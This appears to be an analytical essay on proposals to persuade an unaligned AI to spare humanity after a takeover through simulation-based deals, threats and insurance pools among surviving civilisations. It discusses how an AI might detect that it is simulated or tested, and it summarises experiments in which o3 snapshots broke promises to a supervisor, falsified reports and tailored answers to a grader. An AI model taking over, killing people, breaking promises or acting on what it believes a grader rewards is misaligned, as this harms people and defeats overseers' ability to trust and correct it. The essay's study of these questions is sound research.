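TsviBT based another version of the objection on numbers. Suppose that in the Triassic period the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20 per cent chance of producing a civilisation with an aligned AI, while humans had a 0.01 per cent chance. Successful crocodile civilisations would then outnumber successful human ones by 2,000 to 1, so a young AI might do better to work out what the crocodiles wanted. TsviBT conceded that an AI could more easily predict what humans would ask for, because it has humans to study.

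Matolcsi's answer shows that human simulators are easier to identify than the others, but not that they are more common. Even if they are rare, that may not matter to an AI that maximises expected value. A civilisation of crows that rewards kindness to crows has no reason to object if an AI also spares people. In the example with a reward of 20 planets, the AI gives a 45 per cent probability to simulators who aren't friendly to humans. To change its decision, they would have to leave it more than 1.1 planets worse off, on average, for sparing Earth, and it is hard to see why a varied group of unknown simulators would oppose mercy so strongly.

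But an AI might not do this calculation. Matolcsi thinks he is probably in a simulation and hasn't found anything he should do differently because of it. He says an AI would have a much better idea of what its simulators wanted, and the written record supports him on that. If the AI ended up as unsure as he is, though, it might also carry on as before.

Soares later added that many of the competing offers wouldn't come from simulators. An AI in another branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in our branch turned its last planet into staples. Such an offer conflicts with sparing Earth, at least once Earth is the only planet left to trade, so humanity's friends would have to outbid it.

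### Can an AI tell that it is in a simulation?

The optimist in Soares's essay also suggests raising a young AI in a series of increasingly complex simulations, so that it is never sure when it has reached the real world. Soares replies that it will be sure, because the real world has vastly more computing power than any simulation people can build, and is the first world where the AI can find a convincing explanation of where it came from and what it is running on.

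The AI could also test whether it is in a simulation. It could make extremely clever trades on the stock market and see how the market reacted, which might be very hard to fake without simulating the traders' brains. Or it could build an enormous computer and use it to factor a very large number. The AI could easily check the answer by multiplying the factors, and a correct answer would show that somebody had supplied the huge amount of computing power needed to find them.

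Matolcsi agrees that people today couldn't fool a superintelligence. But his simulators would control much of a universe and have superintelligent help, so they could factor the number. The young AI couldn't know what kinds of computers the simulators had, or even whether their physics matched the physics it observed. The simulators might also interfere with its sensors or its reasoning, although Matolcsi isn't sure that this would be ethical.

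A commenter called dxu raised a harder problem. The survivors don't know exactly what happened in other worlds, so they have to guess, and nearly all their detailed guesses would describe histories that never happened anywhere. An ideal reasoner would therefore expect most simulated AIs to be in worlds that were noticeably wrong. If its own world matched real physics and history perfectly, it could conclude that it was almost certainly not simulated. As dxu acknowledged, this depends on being able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which a real AI may not be able to do.

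Soares agreed that this would make it hard to fool a superintelligence, even for another superintelligence. The simulators could intercept the AI's checks on its own reasoning, but he thought this would strain the trade and come close to a threat. He still didn't think the problem was decisive. The survivors could look for real alien civilisations that were about to build an AI and watch them in secret, so they wouldn't have to guess what a real history looked like. This only works if there are such aliens within reach.

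The simulators' ethics could also help an AI tell whether its world is simulated. Matolcsi wants every being in the simulations to end up glad that it was created. He would prefer the simulated humans to be actors, or to have no inner experience. But he accepts that the simulations may contain sentient AIs, because if the survivors refused to simulate them, a sentient AI would know that its world was real.

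Matolcsi can't fix every case like this. Suppose people accidentally built an AI that was always miserable but still wanted to survive and make paperclips. It could reason that no decent simulator would have created it, conclude that it was in base reality, and kill everyone. Matolcsi would rather accept that risk than create such AIs in simulations. A perfectly happy AI might also create a miserable being to see whether anyone stopped it. His rule against testing forbids this, and the simulators would step in before the AI could do it.

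The rule discourages an AI from looking for evidence, but the AI may still come across some by accident. This matters less when the reward is larger. If the survivors offer 10 planets, a causal reasoner needs about a 9 per cent chance of being in one of their simulations to take the deal, but if they offer 1,000, it needs only about 0.1 per cent. A generous offer can therefore still work on an AI that strongly suspects its world is real, but not on one that is nearly certain, as Soares expects a mature superintelligence to be. Detection matters much less for an updateless AI, which could keep the deal even if it were nearly certain.

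### Paying an AI with its own resources

In another of the optimist's schemes, humans promise to run many copies of the AI in the future and reward the ones that treat people well. The AI can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, so it is supposed to treat people well in case it is a copy. But the humans plan to run these copies in the half of the universe that the original AI gives them, so the plan depends on the original AI cooperating first.

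In Soares's comparison, an AI that keeps everything gets one universe of paperclips, while an AI that gives humans half gets 0.51 of a universe if they spend 1 per cent of the universe on its reward. The number of copies makes no difference, because they exist only if the original gives up half. An AI that decides to keep everything can infer that it is the original.

The problem arises whatever figures he uses. If the AI hands over a share h of the universe and humans return a share r, the AI ends up with 1 − h + r. Humans can't return more than they received, so the AI's share is never more than 1, and it breaks even only if humans keep nothing.

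Matolcsi accepts all of this. In his version, the reward comes from worlds where humanity solved alignment without the AI's help, so it isn't limited by what the AI gives up. He asks whether Soares thinks humanity had no chance of doing so. Soares doesn't think the chance was zero, but he argues that the worlds where humanity survives may be too small a share of reality to offer AIs enough to spare humanity in the others.

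### Threats and offers

As a last resort, the optimist imagines an AI that cares only about its own experience and wants a reward signal to stay at 1 for as long as possible. In the few worlds where humans survive, they would run a vast number of copies of this AI and set the signal to 0 for any copy that betrays them. Humans would then control almost every copy, so the optimist concludes that the AI should give in.

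Soares points out that this is a threat in the technical sense. People will threaten an AI that gives in to threats, and in his example its copies get an average reward of 0.5. Nobody has any reason to run copies of an AI that never gives in, so there will very likely be just one of it, with a reward of 1.

The optimist insists that the humans would go through with the punishment anyway. Soares replies that, for this to work, they would have to establish that the AI doesn't respond to threats and then punish it knowing that this achieves nothing. Anyone who defends the threat by saying that it might work has conceded that they wouldn't do this. An AI that gave in to people who seemed irrational enough to punish it anyway would also encourage others to make themselves irrational by damaging their own minds, hide the evidence, and then demand everything it had. Soares allows that an AI might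 give in if it could never meet anyone who would exploit it like this, but he doesn't think we live in such a world.

Matolcsi agrees that nobody should make such threats, mainly because he thinks it is wrong to wreck what another agent cares about. His simulators don't punish an AI that refuses the deal. It forgoes the reward and can usually retire to a server. For a paperclip maximiser, this is an offer rather than a threat, because refusing gets it no extra paperclips, the same as if nobody had run any simulations.

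The case of AIs that care about their own experience is less clear. Suppose a refusing copy on its server gets a reward of 0.2. Each extra copy makes an AI slightly better off if it adds up the rewards of all its copies, but worse off if it cares about the average, because a million copies at 0.2 pull the average down from 1 to almost 0.2. So an AI that cares about the average could see even a fairly kind retirement as a threat.

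The separate bargain Matolcsi suggests for AIs that only want to survive has the same problem. In those simulations, an AI that harms people has at most a 25 per cent chance of being kept alive. Suppose such an AI thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that it would certainly survive in base reality if it killed everyone. The simulations then reduce its chance of surviving after killing everyone from 100 per cent to at most 62.5 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25). Matolcsi wants even this AI to gain from having been created, and a simulated copy might well prefer a 25 per cent chance of survival to never existing. But an AI that doesn't know whether it is simulated could reasonably see the simulators as a danger and refuse to bargain, as Soares predicts.

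Other critics think that accepting even the ordinary offer would be a weakness. The commenter Lao Mein argued that an AI willing to give up resources because of hypothetical simulators would fall for any similar story, and that others would exploit it long before it could take over the world. Another commenter, Ape in the coat, thought that people would have to specially design an AI to fall for such arguments, which would leave a huge exploitable flaw in its reasoning. Greenblatt replied to Ape in the coat that the proposal is a trade that leaves the AI with more resources in expectation. That is a good answer as long as the AI can distinguish offers that someone will honor from made-up ones, which takes better judgement than refusing them all.

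Habryka objected to fooling young AIs at all, because he thought it would be very hard and would probably provoke retaliation from mature superintelligences. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't trying to trick an AI into acting against its own interests. In a footnote to his essay, he explains that he took the word "bamboozle" in the title from a section heading in Soares's essay because he thought it sounded cool, and that the proposal doesn't depend on a clever trick. The simulations do hide the truth from the AI for a while, but an AI that wants planets benefits from accepting the deal.

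### How much of the case still applies?

Soares's supporters and critics disagree about what his essay was meant to prove. Greenblatt thinks the essay is right that decision theory won't get humanity a large share of the universe, but he says it also tries to rule out very small shares, mostly by attacking weak arguments for them. Habryka reads it more narrowly, as arguing that trade between worlds can spread the benefits of successful alignment but can't replace alignment, because somebody has to succeed before there is anything to trade. Matolcsi agreed with much of this but was sure most readers had taken the essay to mean that no argument about simulations would save them or their families.

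Habryka's narrower claim is correct, and Matolcsi's proposal is consistent with it. The premises about present-day simulations and about rewarding an AI with its own resources rule out only schemes weaker than Matolcsi's. The same is true of the premise about threats, unless the AI cares about its own survival or experience. Every scheme must make cooperation worthwhile, and Matolcsi's at least includes someone who could provide the reward.

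Two of the essay's objections still count against the strongest version of the deal. A young AI might be unable to make a lasting commitment, and it might not think merciful simulators are likely enough to be worth pleasing. Neither objection shows that the deal must fail, but together they make it unsafe to assume an AI would accept it and keep to it. In his later comments, Soares put less weight on either objection than on whether the survivors would have enough to offer.

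## Could the civilisations that succeed afford the price?

The price depends on what an AI gives up by sparing people. In Matolcsi's main example this is one planet, but he concedes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the AI may lose more from delay. The fastest way to spread through space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. An AI that had to leave room for people might start later, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach while it waited.

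### What a year's delay costs

The galaxies move out of reach because the expansion of space is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a light signal sent from Earth now could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year that region loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of its volume. Matolcsi cites both figures correctly. Three galaxies contain far more than ten planets, so his original offer wouldn't compensate an AI that wanted every star it could get. But the loss is a tiny share of what the AI could still reach. Ord estimates that even a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent, assuming that the expansion keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts.

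Aliens could increase the loss from delay, because they might settle regions that the AI would otherwise have reached first. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources within reach. If aliens surrounded the AI at that distance and expanded as fast as it did, the loss would be closer to three parts in 100 million, because shrinking a sphere's radius by a small percentage shrinks its volume by about three times that percentage. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers, most of which are guesses.

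The length of the delay is one of those guesses. Matolcsi would be surprised if sparing people delayed the AI by more than a year. It could build its industry on Mars, and it would be wise to take some time to make sure it could control its probes before launching them. Ord similarly argues that delaying human expansion by a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. An AI that was already waiting for its own reasons would lose little by leaving people alive in the meantime.

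The same comparison also counts against sparing people. If leaving them alive adds one chance in 100 million that the AI loses everything, that is as bad for it as a year's delay in a universe with aliens. Habryka thought this risk was a large part of what the AI would give up by sparing people. He agreed that an AI whose victory was guaranteed might not give up very much, though he still thought it would be too much to be worthwhile. Before victory is guaranteed, an extra year gives somebody else time to build a hostile AI. Matolcsi's terms partly deal with this, since they let the AI stop anyone from building a rival before it does anything else for the humans. Matolcsi also couldn't see why a takeover would require hunting down everyone in Argentina.

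Greenblatt guessed that survivors would have to give up between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources to stop an AI from killing people once it had nearly complete control. He expected that changing how it took over would require much more. He also warned that delay would be extremely damaging to an AI in close competition with other AIs, and that some AIs might care more about getting things sooner.

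Matolcsi accepts that the deal would not deter an AI from killing people when doing so helps it take over. He would deduct planets from its payment for the people it kills, but losing a few planets is negligible compared with a better chance of being the first AI to take over and going on to conquer the universe. He doubts that an AI would drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but nothing in the deal would stop it from bombing the United States if that brought it closer to control. Even if the deal worked exactly as he hopes, a very large number of people could still die.

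### How the price rises as survival gets rarer

As explained earlier, an updateless AI should spare people if pR > (1 − p)C. Here C and R are fractions of a universe instead of numbers of planets, and all the universes are the same size. The survivors must therefore give up more than C(1 − p)/p of what they own. The table shows this minimum for three values of C. The last column illustrates Greenblatt's point about takeover, with an AI that accepts an extra 1 per cent chance of losing everything by choosing a gentler method.

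| Share of worlds that survive (p) | Year's delay, no aliens (C = 1 in 5 billion) | Year's delay, with aliens (C = 1 in 100 million) | Gentler takeover (C = 1 in 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 50 million | 1 in a million | 99 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times everything they own |
| 1 in 10 billion | Twice everything they own | 100 times everything they own | 100 million times everything they own |
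| 2^−75 | 8 trillion times everything they own | 400 trillion times everything they own | 4 × 10^20 times everything they own |

If p is 50 per cent, a hundred-millionth of the survivors' resources would be enough to cover a year's delay. Matolcsi imagines the universe divided equally among everyone alive today, in which case 80 people who cared enough could provide that share, though he would want more of them so that the offer had some margin. If p is 1 per cent, a millionth would be enough. Greenblatt's upper figure of a ten-millionth would then fall short if there are aliens, but would be more than enough if there aren't.

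The deal stops being feasible roughly when p falls below C, because the survivors would then have to give up everything they had. That happens when about one world in 100 million survives for a year's delay with aliens, and about one in 100 for the gentler takeover in the last column. Survivors might easily be able to secure people's lives after a takeover but have no hope of preventing the violence during it.

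### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares thinks p might be far too small for any of this to work. In the comments on his 2022 essay, he warned that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean success in 20 per cent of quantum branches. For example, a student who has just handed in an exam may think she is as likely to have passed as failed. Her answers are already on the paper, so unless the marking is very erratic, she has passed in nearly all the branches that split off from now on or failed in nearly all of them, though she doesn't know which.

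Someone might be equally unsure about alignment because they don't know how hard the problem is. A civilisation like ours might be able to solve it, or might be nowhere near good enough. The facts of computer science are the same in every branch, so if the problem is too hard for us, it is also too hard for nearly everyone in closely related branches, and the few who survive must have had a long run of luck.

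Soares put the run at 75 events, each with even odds, that all have to go the right way. Survivors would then exist in 2^−75 of branches, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Ord estimates that there are between 10^21 and 10^23 stars within reach, so survivors who gave up everything they owned could offer the AI about one star. Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it marked the point where survivors could no longer buy a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate of humanity's chances. He guessed that if we fail, the people who die survive in a much smaller share of branches than that, at least if we count only survivors they would recognise as themselves.

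The answer depends on how far back the branches split. In an extreme case Soares described, people can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching, and almost no branch that splits off then has any survivors. Survival is more likely in branches that split off earlier. He thought that 50 years ago, 75 lucky events would very likely have been enough for survival, because they could have changed which people were born. For branches splitting off in 2024, he guessed that a doomed Earth would need more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

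He thinks going further back creates other problems. The survivors are more distant relatives, who may care more about people closer to themselves. They also have many other doomed populations to rescue, and may struggle to tell which of those populations ever existed.

Matolcsi didn't see why the branches had to split off so recently. He thinks the relevant chance of success is that of a civilisation roughly like ours, perhaps starting from 200 years ago. The survivors only have to be similar enough to us that his writing the proposal here is evidence that somebody there would carry out something like it. He expects such similarity to be common, since people in successful civilisations were probably also unsure beforehand whether they would succeed.

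He also had a good answer to the worry about having too many people to rescue. Distant survivors have many failed branches to save, but there are also many surviving branches to share the work. Only the ratio of failed to surviving branches matters, and the condition already includes it. If 1 per cent of all the branches since 1824 succeed, each surviving civilisation has to pay for 99 others, whether there are a hundred branches or a trillion. This leaves open whether distant survivors would care enough to pay and whether they could identify the right AIs. Soares later changed his mind on the second question.

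### Would such odds make safety work pointless?

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that nobody who believed in odds like 2^−75 should be working on AI safety. Matolcsi pointed out that quantum events decided whether Soares or a sibling was born. If all the quantum events of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by at most 2^−75, Soares's career couldn't change it by more than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

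Soares answered by imagining a universe where physics has already settled everything. People there don't know whether they will live or die, and he sees no reason for them to give up just because the outcome is fixed. He thinks we still don't know, for example, how well the public responds to arguments or how sensibly governments would act if public opinion changed. He works for the sake of worlds where such things can still make a difference, and Earth in those worlds need not be as doomed as it looks to him.

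Matolcsi thought this missed the point, because ordinary chance events also affect how much work people get done. An important researcher might die or get seriously ill, or a scandal might end her career. More often, people lose weeks to minor illnesses. If a year of somebody's work noticeably affects the outcome, then a little luck over a year should too.

Greenblatt tried to quantify this. Suppose Soares is 35 and the risk of takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if he had never existed. One lucky quantum event 35 years ago could have produced someone equally useful, so 75 such events should reduce the risk by more than one in 10 billion, which is vastly more than 2^−75. For branches that split off only ten years ago, he imagined using about ten events to keep Soares from getting ill, giving him one more week of work in a 20-year career and reducing the risk by about one in 10 trillion.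 Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy, because it averages over worlds where Soares's work is useful and worlds where it is useless.

Soares can consistently expect his work to help on average and think that if Earth is doomed, almost no nearby branch escapes. But the argument does make it hard to believe in odds as low as 2^−75 for every world at once.

Even if the argument succeeded, it also wouldn't make the deal affordable. If one branch in 10 billion survives, the survivors have to pay at least twice what they own for a single year's delay. Greenblatt said such odds would be "rough from a trade perspective", and Matolcsi agreed that someone who believed the odds were one in a billion could still have good reason to work on safety, yet find it very hard to pay for keeping people physically alive. His earlier argument, that the survivors can come from a much wider group of civilisations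 than our closest relatives, is a better case for affordability.

### Other bidders

The survivors may also have to compete with others who want something from the same AI. Soares gave the example of an AI in another doomed branch offering to make two planets of paperclips there in exchange for one planet of staples here. He thought such offers could easily beat what humanity's friends could offer.

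Such a bid is hard to make, because two AIs that simply want as much as possible can't both gain from swapping planets. This assumes that they value planets equally, agree about the measures of their branches, and are equally good at making paperclips and staples. Suppose our branch has measure h and the bidder's branch has measure b. The paperclip maximiser gains from trading one planet here for two there only if 2b is greater than h. The staple maximiser gives up those two planets for the one here, so it gains only if h is greater than 2b. These conditions contradict each other, and the same would be true at any other exchange rate.

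Anyone outbidding humanity's descendants would therefore need a special reason to want Earth, and Matolcsi expects such reasons to be rare. Greenblatt considered one exception, aliens who would give a large share of their resources to perform rituals on the original human civilisation. He doubted that they would win the bidding, and pointed out that an AI can copy uploaded minds for free, so it can sell them to more than one buyer.

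Soares considers selling uploads the most likely way for anything human to survive. The AI could scan people's brains as it killed them, keep the scans, and sell copies to aliens it met later. This would take very little of its resources. Greenblatt thought that getting someone to run the uploads eventually should take much less than 10^−25 of a universe, with most of the resources going to saving people's minds in the first place. But the aliens might want the copies for their own purposes, and Matolcsi's offer is mainly meant to keep people alive on Earth.

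### An insurance pool with aliens

Greenblatt proposed an amendment that gives the successful civilisations a much larger group to draw on. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed at alignment could all adopt a policy of paying the AIs of those that fail if they themselves succeed. They don't have to communicate or sign anything, but each has to become a civilisation that would pay if it succeeded, and only such civilisations are rescued if they fail.

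He gave an example with three planets of equal measure. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of a takeover and would spend up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying out. If any one survivor can rescue the others, they all survive unless all three fail. This raises each planet's chance of survival from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, so all three prefer to join the insurance scheme.

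Soares objected that some of the planets could find out more about their chances first. A competent civilisation might look at ours and decline to join, just as nobody wants to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour. The smoker can say that everyone would have agreed to share the risk before they knew who was ill, but the others can answer that they don't smoke. Greenblatt replied that people would want to buy the insurance at age ten, before any of them had started smoking.

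The disagreement is about how much information an updateless agent should ignore. Greenblatt compared the pool to a bet that two sides make on a distant digit of pi before either looks it up. An updateless agent honours such a bet even after learning that it has lost. Soares accepted this for digits of pi, but he thought a civilisation's competence was different because it is closely tied to how well the civilisation reasons. To him, the policy looked like a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Another commenter answered that the aligned AI a civilisation eventually built would make the trade, and that its reasoning had no obvious reason to depend on its makers' competence. Soares said he didn't have a full theory of this, and neither did anyone else in the discussion.

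The pool also works badly if its members tend to fail together. If all three planets always succeed or fail together, the insurance is worthless, because nobody is left to pay when anyone needs it. Greenblatt thought this was unlikely on a large scale. He understood Soares to put the chance of takeover in our world at about 85 per cent, and asked him to consider every civilisation that looks about as competent as ours. He argued that more than 0.1 per cent of them should keep control even if alignment turned out to be very hard. If so, those civilisations could pay for a year's delay everywhere else with about one part in 100,000 of what they owned.

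Soares thought there was a decent chance that failures were much more correlated than that. In many of the worlds where he expected humanity to die, a far better-organised civilisation could have solved the problem and Earth wasn't close, so adding equally unprepared aliens wouldn't help much. He also thought that competent civilisations would find better insurance elsewhere. For instance, a civilisation that feared a few rogues might launch an AI too early could work out what that particular AI would want and offer to trade with it directly.

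More resources would be available if alien civilisations also contributed. Greenblatt suggested that evolved life of all kinds might control around 1 per cent of the resources across all worlds and spend a millionth of that on saving other species from their AIs. The total would be one part in 100 million, about the same as Matolcsi's upper bound for a year's delay and 50 times the figure without aliens. Soares was willing to accept the 1 per cent, but doubted that these civilisations would spend a millionth of their resources on saving aliens in general when they could concentrate on creatures more like themselves.

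Neither of them has evidence for these percentages. But once Soares grants that evolved life wins about 1 per cent of the time, he can no longer say that the rescuers would lack the resources to trade for a year's delay. His remaining doubts about the broad pool are mostly about whether the rescuers would choose to make that trade and whether someone else would offer more.

Matolcsi came to like the insurance idea and said he would emphasise it more if he rewrote the essay. He argued that two of his own suggestions for reducing what successful civilisations would have to give up already worked this way. One was to simulate civilisations even less prepared than ours, so that an AI would suspect that a more capable civilisation had built its world. The other was to simulate universes much smaller than the real one, so that an AI would expect its simulators to have vast resources. In both cases,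 luckier civilisations would give up resources to help unluckier ones. Greenblatt accepted the insurance comparison for differences in competence but not for differences in size, because he expected that rescuing a place with more measure would take more resources.

Greenblatt and Soares ended with fairly modest hopes. Greenblatt put the chance that insurance would matter at about 35 per cent on his own views and 20 per cent on Soares's, assuming that kindness hadn't already achieved most of what insurance could. They agreed that kindness was the more likely reason for anyone to give up resources for such deals.

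### What Soares conceded

The argument with Matolcsi was harder to settle. He offered to bet $100 that impartial judges would side with him on one disputed point, and Soares agreed to a panel of three. They never needed the judges, because Matolcsi convinced Soares of his mistake while they were working out the exact terms in a private document.

The dispute was over whether survivors, who have to guess which AI took over here, could direct their payments to the right AIs. Soares suggested that even after spending enormous resources on the question, they might still have 50 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to 50 coin tosses. If only one branch in a billion survived, that would add another 30 bits, and the total of 80 would exceed the 75 at which they could no longer buy a star. He thought the real uncertainty could easily be 1,000 bits.

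A simple case shows why this doesn't spoil the deal. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of unaligned AI, and survivors choose one at random to receive the whole reward. Each kind is rewarded in only one in 1,000 surviving worlds, but it also took over in only one in 1,000 failed worlds, so it bears only a thousandth of the total sacrifice involved in sparing people. What each kind gains and what it gives up shrink by the same factor, so the deal remains as good as before. This requires survivors to choose each kind about as often as it occurs in reality.

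Soares conceded that the survivors' uncertainty need not meaningfully exceed the real variation among worlds, since in the limit they could watch real aliens instead of guessing. He also conceded that even if their uncertainty was very large, AIs should accept the trade as long as the simulations were convincing, because AIs as a whole would end up controlling more of reality. He called one of his earlier arguments "straightforwardly incorrect". He also accepted that the share of aliens who would give up resources because of an agreement was not vanishingly small, though he had previously implied it was.

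He didn't withdraw the claim that if we fail, closely related branches mostly fail too, leaving surviving humans with little to offer. He still thinks that insurance would be expensive and that others may outbid humanity's friends. He also thinks hiding the simulators adds nothing, because the scheme amounts to an AI selling its makers to aliens. Matolcsi disagrees on this last point. He would still run some simulations of worlds that never evolved naturally, in case an AI noticed that no friendly aliens were within reach and concluded that nobody would buy its makers.

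Soares's other remaining objection is about who the buyers would be. People who say they would rescue aliens from an unaligned AI rarely limit the offer to aliens who would have done the same for them. Soares takes this as a sign that such rescues come more from the rescuer's own values than from any bargain. Other species have other values, so he thinks anyone who did buy us might well do something strange with us. He still considers it fair to tell people that an unaligned AI would kill everyone, with a caveat about aliens when the conversation calls for one.

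## Would the AIs that get built respond to such an offer?

Soares and Matolcsi argued mainly about an AI that wants as many planets as possible and is good at working out how to get them. Nobody knows whether the first AI capable of takeover will be like that. Developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, through training, and the resulting goals could make the deal far easier to strike or make it hopeless.

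### What the AI wants

If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer works whenever it meets the break-even conditions already described. A much smaller chance of being in a simulation is enough if each extra planet matters less to the AI than the last. Suppose an AI could reach 10^21 planets if its world is real, and it values planets by the square root of their number. Giving up one planet in base reality loses it about 1.6 × 10^−11 units of value. Getting 10 planets in a simulation, where it would otherwise have none, gains it about 3.2 units. It should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is at least about one in 200 billion.

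An AI that valued planets by the square of their number would lose 2 × 10^21 units in base reality and gain only 100 in the simulation. It would refuse unless it was nearly certain that it was in the simulation. Such values aren't absurd. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* quotes a comment in which Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones.

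An AI that only wants to survive, or to keep its reward signal high, should be the easiest to win over, because it has little use for another planet. Alex Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, May 2026) analyzes AIs with similar goals, which mainly want to do well in training and tests. He thinks misaligned AIs increasingly look like this in practice, and that humans could satisfy many of them without giving up much.

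It is less clear that a distant civilisation could influence a reward-seeker. A typical reward-seeker, as Mallen describes it, cares only about its reward for the current episode, meaning the stretch of work that its developers score as one unit, so it would not value a billion years of safety on a server. The simulators would have to raise its score before the episode ended, but under Matolcsi's terms the AI gets its reward only after it has rewritten its own code and they have checked the result.

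*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) gives a reason to think that training discourages models from pursuing reward beyond the current episode. After a model finishes a task, developers can ask it, in a separate episode, to explain honestly how it did it. A model that cared about later rewards might hide that it had cheated, so that nobody would fix the loophole, and would then score badly on the explanation. Training would either weaken its interest in later rewards or teach it not to act on that interest.

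The AIs that would accept the smallest rewards may also be the least likely to end up in charge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that an AI that cares only about the return on a single action might be less likely to take over than one that cares about a whole episode. Mallen thinks a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker would probably seize control eventually, because force would be more reliable than trusting humans to keep rewarding it. But he also suspects that competition and reflection might have given it more ambitious goals by then.

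The offer has no effect on an AI that ignores simulation arguments, however much the survivors offer. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which acts as though its world is certainly real, is one example, and developers might create others on purpose. To protect AIs from manipulation, Mallen suggests training them to respond only to incentives from their developers. Developers could, for instance, train copies of an AI in identical-looking situations, with different people choosing the rewards, and deploy only the copy whose rewards they chose themselves. That AI might ignore promises from a distant civilisation just as it would ignore bribes from a criminal. An AI that dismisses simulations for some other reason could still accept the version of the deal that doesn't use them, if it cares about other branches and follows something like updateless decision theory.

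Some AIs might want things that it would be wrong to give them. The reward Matolcsi proposes comes with a ban on torturing sentient beings, so it is worthless to an AI that wants only suffering. Such an AI would have no reason to accept the offer, however likely it thought it was to be in a simulation. The survivors could still reward an AI that wanted both suffering and paperclips, as long as it cared enough about the paperclips. An AI that wanted the people on Earth dead as an end in itself would be harder to persuade, because sparing them would mean giving up what it wanted.

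### Models that act on what they think a grader rewards

The most relevant experiment so far comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AIs for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would change its behaviour if its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, changed. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

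Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40 and 24 per cent. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a simpler example in which a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader wanted even ones, and the model answered 4.

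This experiment does resemble the deal in one way, because the models learned what the grader wanted only by reading about it, as a future AI would learn about the survivors' offer. The late snapshot already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before reading any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that someone would reward honesty.

The differences are much bigger, though. The grader was part of the process that had trained these models, and they could expect it to score them straight away. An AI after a takeover would have to infer that whoever was offering the reward existed at all. Each model also trained on about 20 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word), while the essays about simulation deals are a tiny part of a model's training data. To please the grader, the models gave up only a promise or a style of writing code.

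Models also differ a good deal in how far they follow a grader, and training doesn't always make them follow it more. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. They measured how much more often a model used a particular coding style when it believed the grader preferred that style and some other authority didn't. Training to cheat raised this gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear.

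The offer is hard to test simply by telling a model that it has taken over the world, describing the offer and seeing what it does, because a model that wants to please its testers would spare the humans because the testers would like that. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes the general problem that a model's behaviour is hard to interpret when it depends on what the model believes about its oversight. Some models in the study by Højmark and colleagues recognised the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with the user or with OpenAI's leadership.

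### Would it wonder whether it is simulated?

People who write about these deals find self-location puzzling, and they may wrongly assume that the AI would too. A more capable mind might have worked out how to count copies of itself and found the offer worthless. Or it might regard the question as meaningless and act on the world it observes.

However, some of the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence rather than from confusion. Dr. Evil and his duplicate see the same things, so neither can tell which one he is by thinking harder. Better reasoning could change how likely an AI thinks each possibility is, but it couldn't settle the matter without evidence.

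The question is also more practical for an AI than for a person, because developers constantly test AIs in situations built to look real, and the results affect how they train the AI next. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts.

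These models were right, because somebody was grading them. But suspecting that a laboratory is watching is very different from suspecting that a civilisation spread across many galaxies is. Mallen thinks AIs might become especially suspicious when the stakes are very high, because training rewards them for noticing tests. An AI might therefore hold back at first in case the takeover was a test run by its developers. That reason would weaken as the AI came to control more than any present-day laboratory could fake. After that, only much more powerful simulators could still be watching.

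How an AI counts its possible situations could also determine whether it accepts the offer. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of a third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. "Halfers" say a half, because the coin was fair and she has learned nothing new.

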